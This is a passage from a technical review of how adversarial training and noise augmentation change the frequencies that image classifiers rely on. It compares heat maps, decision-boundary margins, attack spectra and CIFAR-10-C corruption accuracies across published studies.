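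The ImageNet comparison included no adversarially trained model. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) partly fills this gap with heat maps for ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixel images). Adversarial training made the models less sensitive at most frequencies, and they remained sensitive mainly to low ones. The naturally trained models differed between datasets, so fine waves are not the weak point of every such network. On the two CIFAR sets, these models were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, but on Tiny ImageNet they were much more sensitive to low ones.

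In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested 14 people and 76 ImageNet networks, some of them adversarially trained, on photographs with noise in one of seven frequency bands. Each band was one octave wide, meaning its upper frequency was twice its lower one, and the band centres ran from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. For each band, they measured how much noise brought accuracy down to 50%. People were sensitive to noise in a range about one octave wide, while the networks' range was two to four times as wide. Adversarial training made the networks' range even wider, although it should have narrowed the range if it simply removed sensitivity to fine waves.

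Two features of the method make this less contradictory than it seems. Measuring in octaves gives coarse waves a lot of weight, because the octave centred on 1.75 cycles spans little more than one cycle, while the one centred on 56 spans about forty. A model can therefore gain a whole octave by becoming more sensitive to a few very coarse waves. Subramanian and colleagues also reduced all images to 20% of their original contrast before adding the noise, so that pixel values would not reach black or white. Adversarially trained models tend to do badly at low contrast, and a model whose accuracy starts closer to 50% needs less noise in any band to fall below it. That could widen the measured range even if the model's relative sensitivity to different bands stayed the same.

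### How large the test waves are

The waves in a heat map are much larger than the perturbations in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a wave with a norm of 4 in each colour channel has an amplitude of 45/255. A cosine within the usual ℓ∞ limit has a norm of at most 0.71, so the heat map's wave is 5.6 times as large. ImageNet images have more pixels, and a norm of 15.7 there corresponds to an amplitude of about 25/255, about six times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

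The test waves also differ from the noise in Gaussian augmentation, which has a similar total size but is spread over all frequencies. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a norm of about 3.2 per channel, but each wave in it has a norm of only about 0.14. The single wave used for each test in the heat map is 28 times as large.

Low error at high frequencies therefore means that the protection extends well beyond the perturbations used in training. The large waves also help expose the weakness at low frequencies. In the two-feature example from the previous section, a coarse shift of 1 changes neither classifier's prediction for the average input, and only shifts between 2.2 and 6.5 change one prediction but not the other. Likewise, a heat map with a small v could fail to show the low-frequency weakness.

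When v is very large, error rates can be so high that they leave little room to compare models. When Yin and colleagues raised the norm of v to 40 on ImageNet, error rates reached at least 95% over a large area around the centre of the heat map. A heat map is best read as a comparison of models at one chosen norm of v.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) tested smaller waves in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* and explained why waves in particular should disturb convolutional networks. A convolution applies the same filter at every position. If the image wraps around at its edges, the filter changes only a pure wave's strength and position. Apart from mixing colour channels, a stack of such layers without nonlinearities multiplies each wave by an overall gain, so the input change that disturbs the output most is the single wave with the largest gain. Tsuzuku and Sato proved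 that this still holds with skip connections and normalization layers. Layers that shrink the image, such as average pooling, mix a few waves together, so the worst change becomes a combination of those waves.

Real networks are nonlinear, but the prediction held up well. Tsuzuku and Sato measured the fool ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not it was right before. On CIFAR-10, they added the same wave to every image, changing each pixel value by at most 10/255. The wave's norm was about 0.89 per channel, less than a quarter of the norm in Yin and colleagues' maps. Depending on the architecture, the most damaging wave changed the predicted labels of 50.7% to 82.3% of images, compared with 5.0% to 8.1% for random noise within the same limit. The sensitivity of naturally trained networks is therefore not just an effect of unusually large test waves.

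On ImageNet photographs, adding a single wave of size 10/255 changed the predicted labels of 34.6% to 49.7% of images across four architectures. Middle frequencies were the most damaging, and the networks were relatively robust to the highest ones, so finer waves are not always more damaging. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' ImageNet maps, although those only go up to 31 cycles.

Tsuzuku and Sato also ran two comparisons to test whether waves have a special effect. Changing one pixel by the full range from black to white almost never changed a CIFAR-10 or ImageNet label. Fully connected networks, which don't slide filters across the image, mostly had no sensitive frequencies. Together with Ortega Caro and colleagues' hidden-signal experiments, this suggests that part of what a heat map shows comes from convolution rather than from the training data. Small filters also can't separate neighbouring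 frequencies, which explains why the sensitive cells form smooth patches. But all the models in these experiments were naturally trained, so the results don't show how much adversarial training helps against small single waves.

### Sensitivity and reliance

Heat maps measure sensitivity, which is how easily adding energy at a frequency changes a model's output. This differs from reliance, which is how much the model's correct answers depend on the information at that frequency. A model can be sensitive to a frequency that carries no information about the label because it has learned a useless weight for it. It can also rely heavily on a low frequency that is so strong in photographs that adding a little more energy doesn't change the output.

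In the two-feature classifier, sensitivity to a feature is its weight, and reliance on a feature is its contribution to the score. After natural training, the fine feature's weight was 15 times the coarse feature's, but its contribution to the average score was only 2.25 times as large. After training with noise, its weight was still about 70% of the coarse feature's, but its contribution was only about a ninth as large. Someone who measured only the weights would conclude that the noise-trained classifier used both features about equally.

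Papers often use "reliance" for both. For example, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* infers reliance from how the power of adversarial perturbations varies with frequency, which measures sensitivity in the sense used here.

Filtering tests more directly which frequencies a model relies on. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, adversarially trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and passed the clean test images through low-pass filters. Its accuracy was 76.67% without a filter, 75.70% at bandwidth 20 and 74.18% at bandwidth 16. The bandwidth-16 filter removed three quarters of all frequencies and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. For comparison with a naturally trained model, however, they used a figure from Wang and colleagues instead of training a matching network and filtering its inputs.

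Huang and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of model in the same way, using ResNet-18 networks on three datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images. A half-width filter keeps a quarter of the frequencies, and a quarter-width filter keeps a sixteenth.

| Dataset | Training | No filter | Half width | Quarter width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Natural | 94.43 | 46.71 | 17.93 |
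| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 81.98 | 78.63 | 57.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | Natural | 74.95 | 45.46 | 7.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 54.18 | 50.27 | 33.94 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Natural | 60.48 | 18.42 | 2.98 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 46.64 | 32.18 | 14.99 |

The natural models are more accurate than the adversarially trained ones on unfiltered images, but less accurate on all the filtered images in the table. The difference is small on CIFAR-10 at bandwidth 20, where the natural model scores 80.58% and the adversarially trained one 80.71%. At half width, the adversarially trained models keep 96% of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100, but only 69% on Tiny ImageNet. On these larger images, a good part of the adversarially trained model's accuracy still depends on fine waves.

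Coarse waves carry more information than the natural model's collapse suggests. The CIFAR-10 network trained with a low-pass filter in the previous section scored about twice as high as the natural model does here at half width, with slightly fewer frequencies. The natural model has learned to combine coarse and fine waves, and it fails when the fine ones are removed. Part of the gap between the two kinds of model may therefore arise because the natural model was not trained on blurred images, rather than because of how much it normally relies on fine detail.

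Hybrid images avoid some of this problem because they contain both coarse and fine waves. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) combined the frequencies below a cut-off from one image with those above it from an image of a different class. When the cut-off is very low, nearly everything comes from the second image, and a good model gives that image's label. As the cut-off rises, the model switches to the first image's label at a point Li and colleagues call the reversal frequency. A model that relies more on coarse waves switches at a lower cut-off.

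They first compared a baseline network for grey CIFAR-10 images with one trained so that its internal representations resembled activity in the mouse visual cortex. The reversal frequency, as a fraction of the highest frequency along one side, was 0.528 for the baseline and 0.371 for the mouse-guided network. They then tested colour CIFAR-10 models, including six baselines, seven adversarially trained models and two trained for robustness to corruptions. All the robust models had lower reversal frequencies than the baselines. This is the strongest evidence that robust training changes what a model relies on, because the test images contained high frequencies and the robust models gave them less weight.

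In ResNet-20 experiments, Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training produced smoother first-layer filters than natural training. To compare low-frequency with high-frequency content, they also divided the strength of each first-layer activation map's average by the strength of its variation around that average. This ratio rose from 1.00 to 6.36 during adversarial training, but only from 1.01 to 2.03 during natural training. The measure is crude because only the uniform component counts as low-frequency, and even a very broad wave counts as high-frequency.

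### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

Nearly all the comparisons above between natural and robust training used convolutional networks, and vision transformers may rely on different frequencies even before robust training. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested naturally trained models on low-pass filtered clean and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks classified heavily filtered adversarial images almost as accurately as heavily filtered clean ones, so the attack had done little at low frequencies. For transformers, accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on the adversarial images even under heavy filtering. If naturally trained transformers depend less on the highest frequencies, robust training has less of that dependence to remove. Chen and colleagues could not show this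 because their adversarially trained models were all ResNets.

Tests of CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with text from the web, look more like the results for convolutional networks. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that low-frequency perturbations shift CLIP's internal features only slightly, while middle- and high-frequency ones shift them a lot. A low-frequency perturbation had to be 16/255 in size to do as much damage as a high-frequency one of 2/255. The CLIP and CIFAR-10 results are hard to compare directly because "low" is relative to the image. The low band for CLIP reaches 30 cycles, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has at most 16 along a side.

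Models that answer questions about images are also more sensitive to some frequencies than others. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured which frequencies two InternVL 3 models detected best in faint patterns, then added equally strong noise to one band at a time. Accuracy fell most in the bands where detection was best. To test which frequencies models rely on, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) removed either the high or the low frequencies from images and recorded when a model changed its answer. Both kinds of filtering changed answers, and the model's preference for its original answer weakened gradually rather than dropping sharply when a particular band was removed. These models seem to use a broad range of frequencies, as natural image classifiers do.

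There is less evidence on what robust training does to such models. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made heat maps of small vision transformers trained with DINOv2, a method that learns image features without labels. They used half-resolution images for the first three quarters of training, then full-resolution images with Gaussian noise in a random square patch. Compared with ordinary DINOv2 training, this reduced errors most clearly at low to middle frequencies but increased them in a band between middle and high frequencies. Yin and colleagues' maps show a different pattern, but the FastDINOv2 heat map doesn't separate the effects of the noise from those of the change in resolution.

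Zhang and colleagues also tested the noise patches on their own, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 21.7% to 48.7% under Gaussian noise, and by about two points each under fog and reduced contrast. So noise in training does not always reduce a transformer's robustness to coarse changes. This is probably because the patches leave the rest of each picture clean, so fine detail remains useful during training.

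The clearest result on adversarial training comes from CLIP. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the Fourier transform of the filters in the embedding layer, which turns small image patches into the numbers that the transformer processes. They compared the standard model with FARE, a version that other researchers had trained further on adversarial examples. In FARE, the filters were stronger at low frequencies and mostly unchanged or weaker at high ones, so the layer works more like a low-pass filter.

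To test whether this matters, Nie and colleagues moved parts of FARE into the standard model. With FARE's embedding layer alone, accuracy under a strong attack with a limit of 4/255 rose from 0% to 55.0% on Caltech256, a set of photographs of objects. Adding FARE's first attention module raised it to 80.7%. This second gain comes from the module giving almost the same output for every image, rather than from low-pass filtering. Its outputs for random images had an average similarity of 0.95 to its output for a plain white image, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

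The shift away from fine waves therefore occurs in at least one large pretrained transformer, and swapping the layer shows that it contributes to robustness. It is still unknown whether this transformer also does worse at the lowest frequencies, as adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models did compared with natural ones. Its filters cannot settle this, because each covers one small patch and cannot distinguish a uniform change from a wave much longer than the patch. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* compares a natural and an adversarially trained vision transformer on ImageNet, but it uses the spectra of their adversarial perturbations, which do not show how either model handles a large coarse change.

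## How decision boundaries and adversarial perturbations shift

A heat map shows how often a wave of one fixed size causes an error, but not how small a change could cause one or what an attacker could do by combining several waves. To study these questions, researchers have searched for the smallest perturbation within a frequency band that changes the label, and have charted the spectra of the perturbations that attacks produce.

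### Margins by frequency

The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs where its label switches from one class to another. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how far images lie from this boundary in different frequency bands. For an image x, a classifier F and a set S of permitted directions, the margin is the length of the shortest perturbation in S that changes the label:

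$$\mathrm{margin}_S(x) = \min_{\delta\in S}\|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x).$$

For a linear classifier with score w·x, this margin equals |w·x| divided by the length of w's projection onto S. The shifts that flip the average input in the two-feature example are margins of this kind.

Deep networks have no such formula, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary of the approximation. They restricted its steps to one frequency band at a time. DeepFool may miss the shortest perturbation, so the true margins could be somewhat smaller than the measured ones.

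The bands come from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a cosine-only relative of the Fourier transform. Entry k of the DCT corresponds to a cosine with k/2 cycles across the image. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues moved a square block along the diagonal of the table of entries, from low frequencies in both directions to high frequencies in both. For ImageNet the blocks were 16 entries wide, so the first reached 7.5 cycles along each side and the last began at 104. As a control, they repeated the CIFAR-10 and MNIST measurements with random patterns instead of cosines, and the differences between blocks disappeared.

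On MNIST and ImageNet, naturally trained networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were nearly uniform, which suggests these networks use features from the whole spectrum. Different architectures showed a similar pattern on the same dataset.

A large margin in a frequency band shows that the network makes little use of that band, but the band may still contain useful information. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the low frequencies from MNIST and trained a ResNet-18 on the filtered images, it correctly classified 98.71% of the filtered test digits. The high frequencies are therefore enough to identify almost all the digits, though a network trained on the unfiltered images makes little use of them.

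In the reverse experiment, a DenseNet-121 trained on only the lowest quarter of the frequencies in CIFAR-10 images developed large margins at high frequencies. Its accuracy on unfiltered test images was 89.67%, compared with 93.03% for a network trained on the original images. A few extra epochs on filtered images also produced large high-frequency margins in a network already trained on unfiltered ones. Networks therefore seem to keep a decision boundary in a frequency band only while the training data contain features in that band that are useful for classification.

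Adversarial training raised margins on all three datasets, most of all at high frequencies. The training perturbations had ℓ2 limits of 2 for MNIST, 1 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. An ℓ2 limit treats all directions alike, so it cannot explain why high-frequency margins grew most. The result is especially surprising on ImageNet, because the naturally trained network's high-frequency margins were already much larger than the training perturbations.

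### Swapping low and high frequencies

The pattern of margins could come from the images or the architecture. To find out which, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of the DCT entries in every image, so that the strong coarse content moved to the high frequencies and the weak fine content to the low ones. The reversed images look like noise to a person but contain the same information.

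Networks could still learn from the frequency-reversed images. A ResNet-50 reached 68.12% accuracy on reversed ImageNet, compared with 76.15% on the original, although its training stopped after 68 of the planned 90 epochs. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins also reversed, becoming large at low frequencies and small at high ones. They did not exactly mirror the original curves, so the architecture may also have some effect.

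The experiment also tests the linear account's prediction that training on such images should discount the coarse waves instead of the fine ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues adversarially trained networks on the reversed images and also transformed the attacker's limits, so that the permitted perturbations stayed the same. The margins swapped on every dataset they tested, including CIFAR-10, where the swap had been hard to see after natural training. This is good evidence that adversarial training favours coarse waves because they are strong in images.

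The architecture still affected how well adversarial training worked. Reversing the order of frequencies in CIFAR-10 images lowered a naturally trained DenseNet-121's accuracy by less than two percentage points. After adversarial training, the same change lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on clean images and by 12.5 points under attack (from 54.86% to 42.32%). Convolutional networks seem harder to make robust when the strong signal is in the high frequencies.

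### Why ImageNet margins and heat maps seem to disagree

On ImageNet, the natural network's margins are smallest at low frequencies. Yet in Yin and colleagues' heat map, the natural network makes few errors only at the lowest frequencies. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differ in the frequencies they cover, their perturbation sizes and their search methods.

The heat map stops at 31 cycles along each side, which covers only the first four of the fourteen blocks in the margin test, so it leaves out most of the region with large margins. Tsuzuku and Sato's single-wave tests covered the full range, and their results agree with the margins at the highest frequencies.

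At low frequencies, the first block of the margin test mixes very coarse waves with somewhat finer ones. DeepFool can use whichever waves the network is most sensitive to and choose their signs and colours, so one weak direction is enough to make the whole block's margin small. The heat map shows the effect of adding a single wave with random signs, without any search. An ImageNet block contains 768 directions (16 × 16 entries in three colours). In a linear model with equal weights on all 768, the best combination would move the score about 28 times as far as a single wave of the same norm.

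The perturbations also differ in size. A norm of 15.7 in each colour channel gives a total norm of about 27, nine times the ℓ2 limit of 3 used in adversarial training. If a network had a margin of 10 in some frequency band, well above the training limit, a heat map could still show many errors in that band because a perturbation of norm 27 exceeds the margin.

Both results are consistent with a natural ImageNet network that tolerates the coarsest waves, is easy to disturb at low to middle frequencies, and is hard to disturb at the highest ones. The same differences explain how adversarial training could raise the margin in the lowest band of CIFAR-10 while increasing errors under large, very coarse waves. The training protects the network against the most harmful small combination of waves, but not necessarily against one much larger wave.

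### Low-frequency perturbations, high-frequency gains

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that throughout adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the attack's perturbations had nearly all their energy at low frequencies. Surprisingly, the largest gains in margin were at high frequencies, where the perturbations had hardly changed the images.

Their explanation is that a network's boundary depends very sensitively on the exact positions of the training points, so that small shifts in one direction can make the network ignore a different one. They demonstrated this with artificial data of 100 dimensions, only two of which carried information about the class:

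- Along the first direction, one class sits at +ε and the other at −ε, so a single flat boundary separates them, but only by a narrow gap.
- Along the second direction, the classes alternate every 10 units, so separating them requires many boundaries, but the gaps are wide.

The other 98 dimensions contained random noise. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers on versions of this dataset with different values of ε. When ε was below 0.2, the network almost ignored the first direction and separated the classes with the alternating pattern. When ε was above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the flat boundary and ignored the second direction. A shift of a few tenths along the first direction therefore drastically changed the margin along the second. Different random seeds gave the same result.

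They also found that changing a few training images can have a large local effect on the decision boundary. They replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions and continued training a ResNet-18. Around those 100 images, the boundary moved far away in the direction of the original perturbation, while the boundaries around 1,000 unmodified images changed much less. Test accuracy stayed at 90%.

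These experiments show that small shifts can have large effects in other directions, but they don't explain why the effect in photographs is specifically on the fine waves. In the artificial data, the network dropped the alternating pattern because the shift made the other feature easier to use. Adversarial perturbations normally do the opposite and push images towards the wrong class.

The linear account gives a simpler explanation. Under an ℓ2 limit, the worst perturbation of a linear classifier is proportional to its weights, so it reflects the features the model currently uses. In the two-feature example, an attacker would put 99.6% of the energy into the fine feature after natural training, but about two thirds of it into the coarse feature after training with noise. The margin along the fine feature grew from 0.43 to 3.1. The perturbations are mainly coarse because the model has already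 lost most of its fine weight. If that weight grew again, the attacker would have a reason to use the fine feature. A network trained adversarially from the start may never rely on fine waves enough for an attacker to target them.

The two explanations are compatible. The linear one explains the direction of the change, and the artificial data show that the change can be abrupt in a deep network.

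### The spectra of adversarial perturbations

If perturbations reflect the features a model uses, their spectra should differ between naturally and adversarially trained models. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image and averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the perturbations that caused errors. The naturally trained model's perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies, while the adversarially trained model's had most of their energy at low frequencies, with a spectrum close to that of natural images.

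Yin and colleagues caution that such statistics depend on how an attack builds its perturbations. PGD with an ℓ∞ limit, for example, keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which turns smooth gradients into patterns with hard edges. These edges add some high-frequency energy that the model may not respond to.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the shift from fine to coarse also depends on the dataset. They plotted the DCT of the gradient of a model's highest output with respect to the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the gradients of naturally trained models were strongest at high frequencies and moved towards low ones after adversarial training. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, they were already at low to middle frequencies after natural training, and adversarial training concentrated them further. The pattern held for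 a second architecture and for ℓ2 attacks. It also held for smaller versions of the images, so it isn't just a result of CIFAR-10's low resolution.

Maiya and colleagues also confined attacks to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency perturbations worked best against the naturally trained model, and low-frequency ones worked best against the adversarially trained model. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum but didn't change which frequencies were most vulnerable. This agrees with the margins, which are small at low frequencies on ImageNet even before adversarial training.

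Architecture also affects the spectrum of the perturbations. Ortega Caro and colleagues, whose hidden-signal experiments linked small convolution filters to fine waves, compared perturbations of different networks trained on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of networks with small filters reused across the image had more high-frequency energy than those of fully connected networks or networks with different filters at each position. In linear networks with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide, smaller filters had a larger share of their energy at high frequencies, and adding layers increased the difference.

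On MNIST, the architectures produced similar perturbations, perhaps because the low frequencies in digits are so informative that even a network biased towards high frequencies has little need for the high ones. Ortega Caro and colleagues instead attribute the similarity to a lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits, but the network that scored 98.71% without low frequencies shows that the digits contain plenty of it.

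To compare transformers with convolutional networks fairly, Ortega Caro and colleagues stopped training a ResNet-18 when its accuracy was near 80%, about the same as that of their vision transformers. The transformers' perturbations had more energy at low frequencies than the ResNet's. A transformer's first layer still resembles a convolution because it applies the same weights to every patch of the image. When each patch had its own weights instead, the perturbations moved to even lower frequencies. None of the models was robust, since the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time against each one.

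Chen and colleagues tested which frequencies cause a model's errors, since high energy at a frequency doesn't prove that it causes them. They combined the low frequencies of an adversarial CIFAR-10 image with the high frequencies of the clean original, and vice versa. The middle and high frequencies of the adversarial images caused the errors in a naturally trained ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused them in an adversarially trained one. Adversarial images made to attack the robust model still had more high-frequency energy than clean images, but this energy contributed less to the errors.

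*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a third kind of classifier to the comparison, a linear layer trained to predict the class from a diffusion model's fixed internal features. The paper reports that on CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations of this classifier had little high-frequency energy and resembled those of an adversarially trained model, which makes sense for a network trained to remove noise. But the classifier was more robust than a standard one only against small perturbations, and it still needed adversarial training to compete with robust models. Each spectrum is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows the shape of each spectrum but not how sensitive each model is overall.

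The standard ImageNet model in the same comparison was a vision transformer. Its perturbations had less high-frequency energy than those of the standard CIFAR-10 model, but it still relied more on middle frequencies than the other two ImageNet classifiers did.

### Why removing fine waves is a weak defence

Researchers have several times proposed JPEG compression as a defence for natural models, because it discards much of an image's fine detail and so could remove high-frequency perturbations before classification. Yin and colleagues explain why it should fail against a determined attacker. The natural model is not robust at any frequency except perhaps the very lowest, so an attacker who searches the frequencies that survive compression will still find errors.

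A filter can make the remaining waves easier to attack. Removing the fine feature from the naturally trained two-feature classifier lowers the average score from 13 to 4. Shifts of the fine feature then have no effect, but the coarse shift needed to flip the average input falls from 6.5 to 2 because, as after training with noise, the fine evidence no longer outweighs a coarse disturbance.

Filtering helps against an attacker who doesn't expect it, but not enough. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the attacks targeted unfiltered convolutional networks, and low-pass filters raised accuracy from 0% to a peak of around 40%. Narrower filters did worse because they removed too much of the image, and wider ones because they let too much of the attack through.

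Attackers can also defeat defences based on transforming the image without knowing the model or the defence. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) did this by restricting the search to low frequencies in black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only a model's outputs. The restriction also reduced the number of queries by a factor of two to four. Maiya and colleagues add that the early successes of blur and JPEG compression came mostly from experiments on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, attacks already use lower frequencies, so filtering removes less of the perturbation.

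Some newer defences use filtering more selectively. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* compares CLIP's internal features for an image before and after a low-pass filter. If they differ a lot, the method treats the image as adversarial and adjusts its pixels to move the features towards those of the filtered version and away from those of the original. The paper reports an average improvement of 18.1% over earlier defences of this type under a strong gradient attack. CLIP suits the approach because low-frequency attacks on it need much larger perturbations. But an attacker who knows how the detector works can try to keep the difference between the filtered and unfiltered features small.

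Adversarially trained models have a related weakness. RBC Borealis, a research lab, notes that attack searches almost always find high-frequency perturbations, so defences designed around these might not stop low-frequency ones. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this on the leading ImageNet defences of the time by restricting a standard iterative attack to low DCT frequencies and comparing its success with that of the unrestricted version.

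The low-frequency attack was highly effective against adversarially trained models and against defences that preprocess the image, but it had no advantage when only naturally trained models were involved. Sharma and colleagues measured how much less often each attack succeeded against a defended model than against an undefended one. The gap was consistently smaller for the low-frequency attack, and it nearly vanished when they made the perturbations against adversarially trained models. They concluded that these defences had left the low-frequency weaknesses of ordinary models roughly unchanged.

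This seems to contradict Maiya and colleagues, who found that adversarial training helped at every frequency on ImageNet. Perturbation size may explain much of the difference. Maiya and colleagues used a limit of 4/255, whereas Sharma and colleagues discuss a competition limit of 16/255. Adversarial training could increase low-frequency margins enough to matter at the smaller limit but not at the larger.

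Low-frequency perturbations are also visible to people at 16/255, though Maiya and colleagues, who used larger images and smaller limits, found them imperceptible. Sharma and colleagues question the ℓ∞ norm as a measure of distortion because of this visibility, since the norm gives the same value to faint grain and to a conspicuous change in shading across the whole picture.

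## Accuracy under fog, reduced contrast and other corruptions

The waves in a heat map and the perturbations of an attack are artificial, but fog and poor light occur in real photographs. The frequency account predicts that robust training improves accuracy under noise and blur and reduces it under fog and low contrast. Results on CIFAR-10-C mostly match this prediction, but the size of the accuracy losses depends on which naturally trained model is used for comparison, and reduced contrast is a poor example of a low-frequency change.

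### Results on CIFAR-10-C

Ford and colleagues report percentage accuracy under fog and reduced contrast at each of the five severities. They trained their Gaussian model with noise that had a standard deviation of up to 0.1, and their adversarially trained network is one that Mądry and colleagues released.

| Corruption | Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Natural | 94.7 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 85.7 |
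| Contrast | Adversarial | 86.7 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.4 | 55.3 |
| Contrast | Gaussian | 90.5 | 77.1 | 63.7 | 43.7 | 19.4 |
| Fog | Natural | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 76.6 |
| Fog | Adversarial | 86.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 44.2 |
| Fog | Gaussian | 91.5 | 86.1 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 38.0 |

At the lowest severity, the adversarially trained network trails the natural model by about as much as it does on clean images. At the highest, it trails by 30 points under reduced contrast and 32 points under fog. The Gaussian model does even worse, and its 19.4% accuracy under reduced contrast is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Raising the ceiling on the training noise from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the Gaussian model's average accuracy over the five severities from 58.9% to 41.5% under reduced contrast and from 71.5% to 51.8% under fog.

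The gains under noise are just as large. Averaged over severities, accuracy under shot noise is 59.3% for the natural model, 82.8% for the adversarially trained one and 91.8% for the Gaussian one. Under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the figures are 53.3%, 68.8% and 81.5%.

The results for blur are less clear. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both raise accuracy under frosted glass blur from 51% to about 80%. Under the other four kinds of blur, adversarial training raises accuracy by at most seven points and lowers it by up to two, while Gaussian augmentation lowers it on all four, including by almost ten points under motion blur. The frequency account does not predict these losses, because a model that has merely stopped using fine waves should not lose accuracy when blur removes them.

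Yin and colleagues trained their own natural and Gaussian models, as well as two networks with a fixed filter in front, one low-pass and one high-pass. Their figures for the adversarially trained network match those of Ford and colleagues, so both groups almost certainly tested the same network. Each corruption figure below is an average over the five severities.

| Test images | Natural | Gaussian | Adversarial | Low-pass | High-pass |
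|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 36.2 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 72.1 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 62.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
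| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 67.5 |
| mCE (natural = 100) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 89 | 144 |

The fifteen corruptions differ slightly from the standard list, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.

### The high-frequency share of a corruption

To put all the corruptions on one scale, Yin and colleagues measured what fraction of each corruption's energy lies at high frequencies. If C(X) is the corrupted version of an image X, and H is a high-pass filter of bandwidth 27, the fraction is

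$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|_2^2}{\|C(X)-X\|_2^2},$$

averaged over all test images and all five severities. The filter keeps 729 of the 1,024 frequencies, so noise with a flat spectrum scores about 0.71, while a uniform shift in brightness scores 0.

The filter keeps a square around the highest frequency, so a wave counts as high-frequency here only if it completes at least 3 cycles both down and across the image. Even narrow vertical stripes, with 12 cycles across and none down, therefore count as low-frequency.

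Yin and colleagues plotted each model's change in accuracy on each corruption, relative to the natural model, against the corruption's high-frequency share, and fitted a straight line for each model. The lines slope upward for Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training and the low-pass filter. These models gain accuracy on corruptions with a large high-frequency share and lose accuracy on those with a small one. The high-pass network loses the most accuracy on high-frequency corruptions.

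The trend is real, but each line is based on only fifteen corruptions, eight of which are kinds of noise or blur. The fraction also leaves out the size of the change and whether the corruption adds waves, as noise does, or removes them, as blur does. Both matter to a classifier. Brightness and fog are both low-frequency changes, yet the adversarially trained network is 8 points behind the naturally trained one under brightness and 17 points behind under fog.

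### Filters in front of the network

A low-pass filter tests the hypothesis more directly, because it forces a network to use coarse waves without any noise or adversary in training. The filter used on CIFAR-10 has a bandwidth of 15, so it removes every wave with more than 7 cycles in either direction. Compared with the natural model, the network with this filter is 31 points more accurate under frosted glass blur and 17 points more accurate under Gaussian blur, but 8 points less accurate under fog and 13 points less accurate under reduced contrast. This is good evidence that losing fine detail is enough to weaken a model under fog and low contrast.

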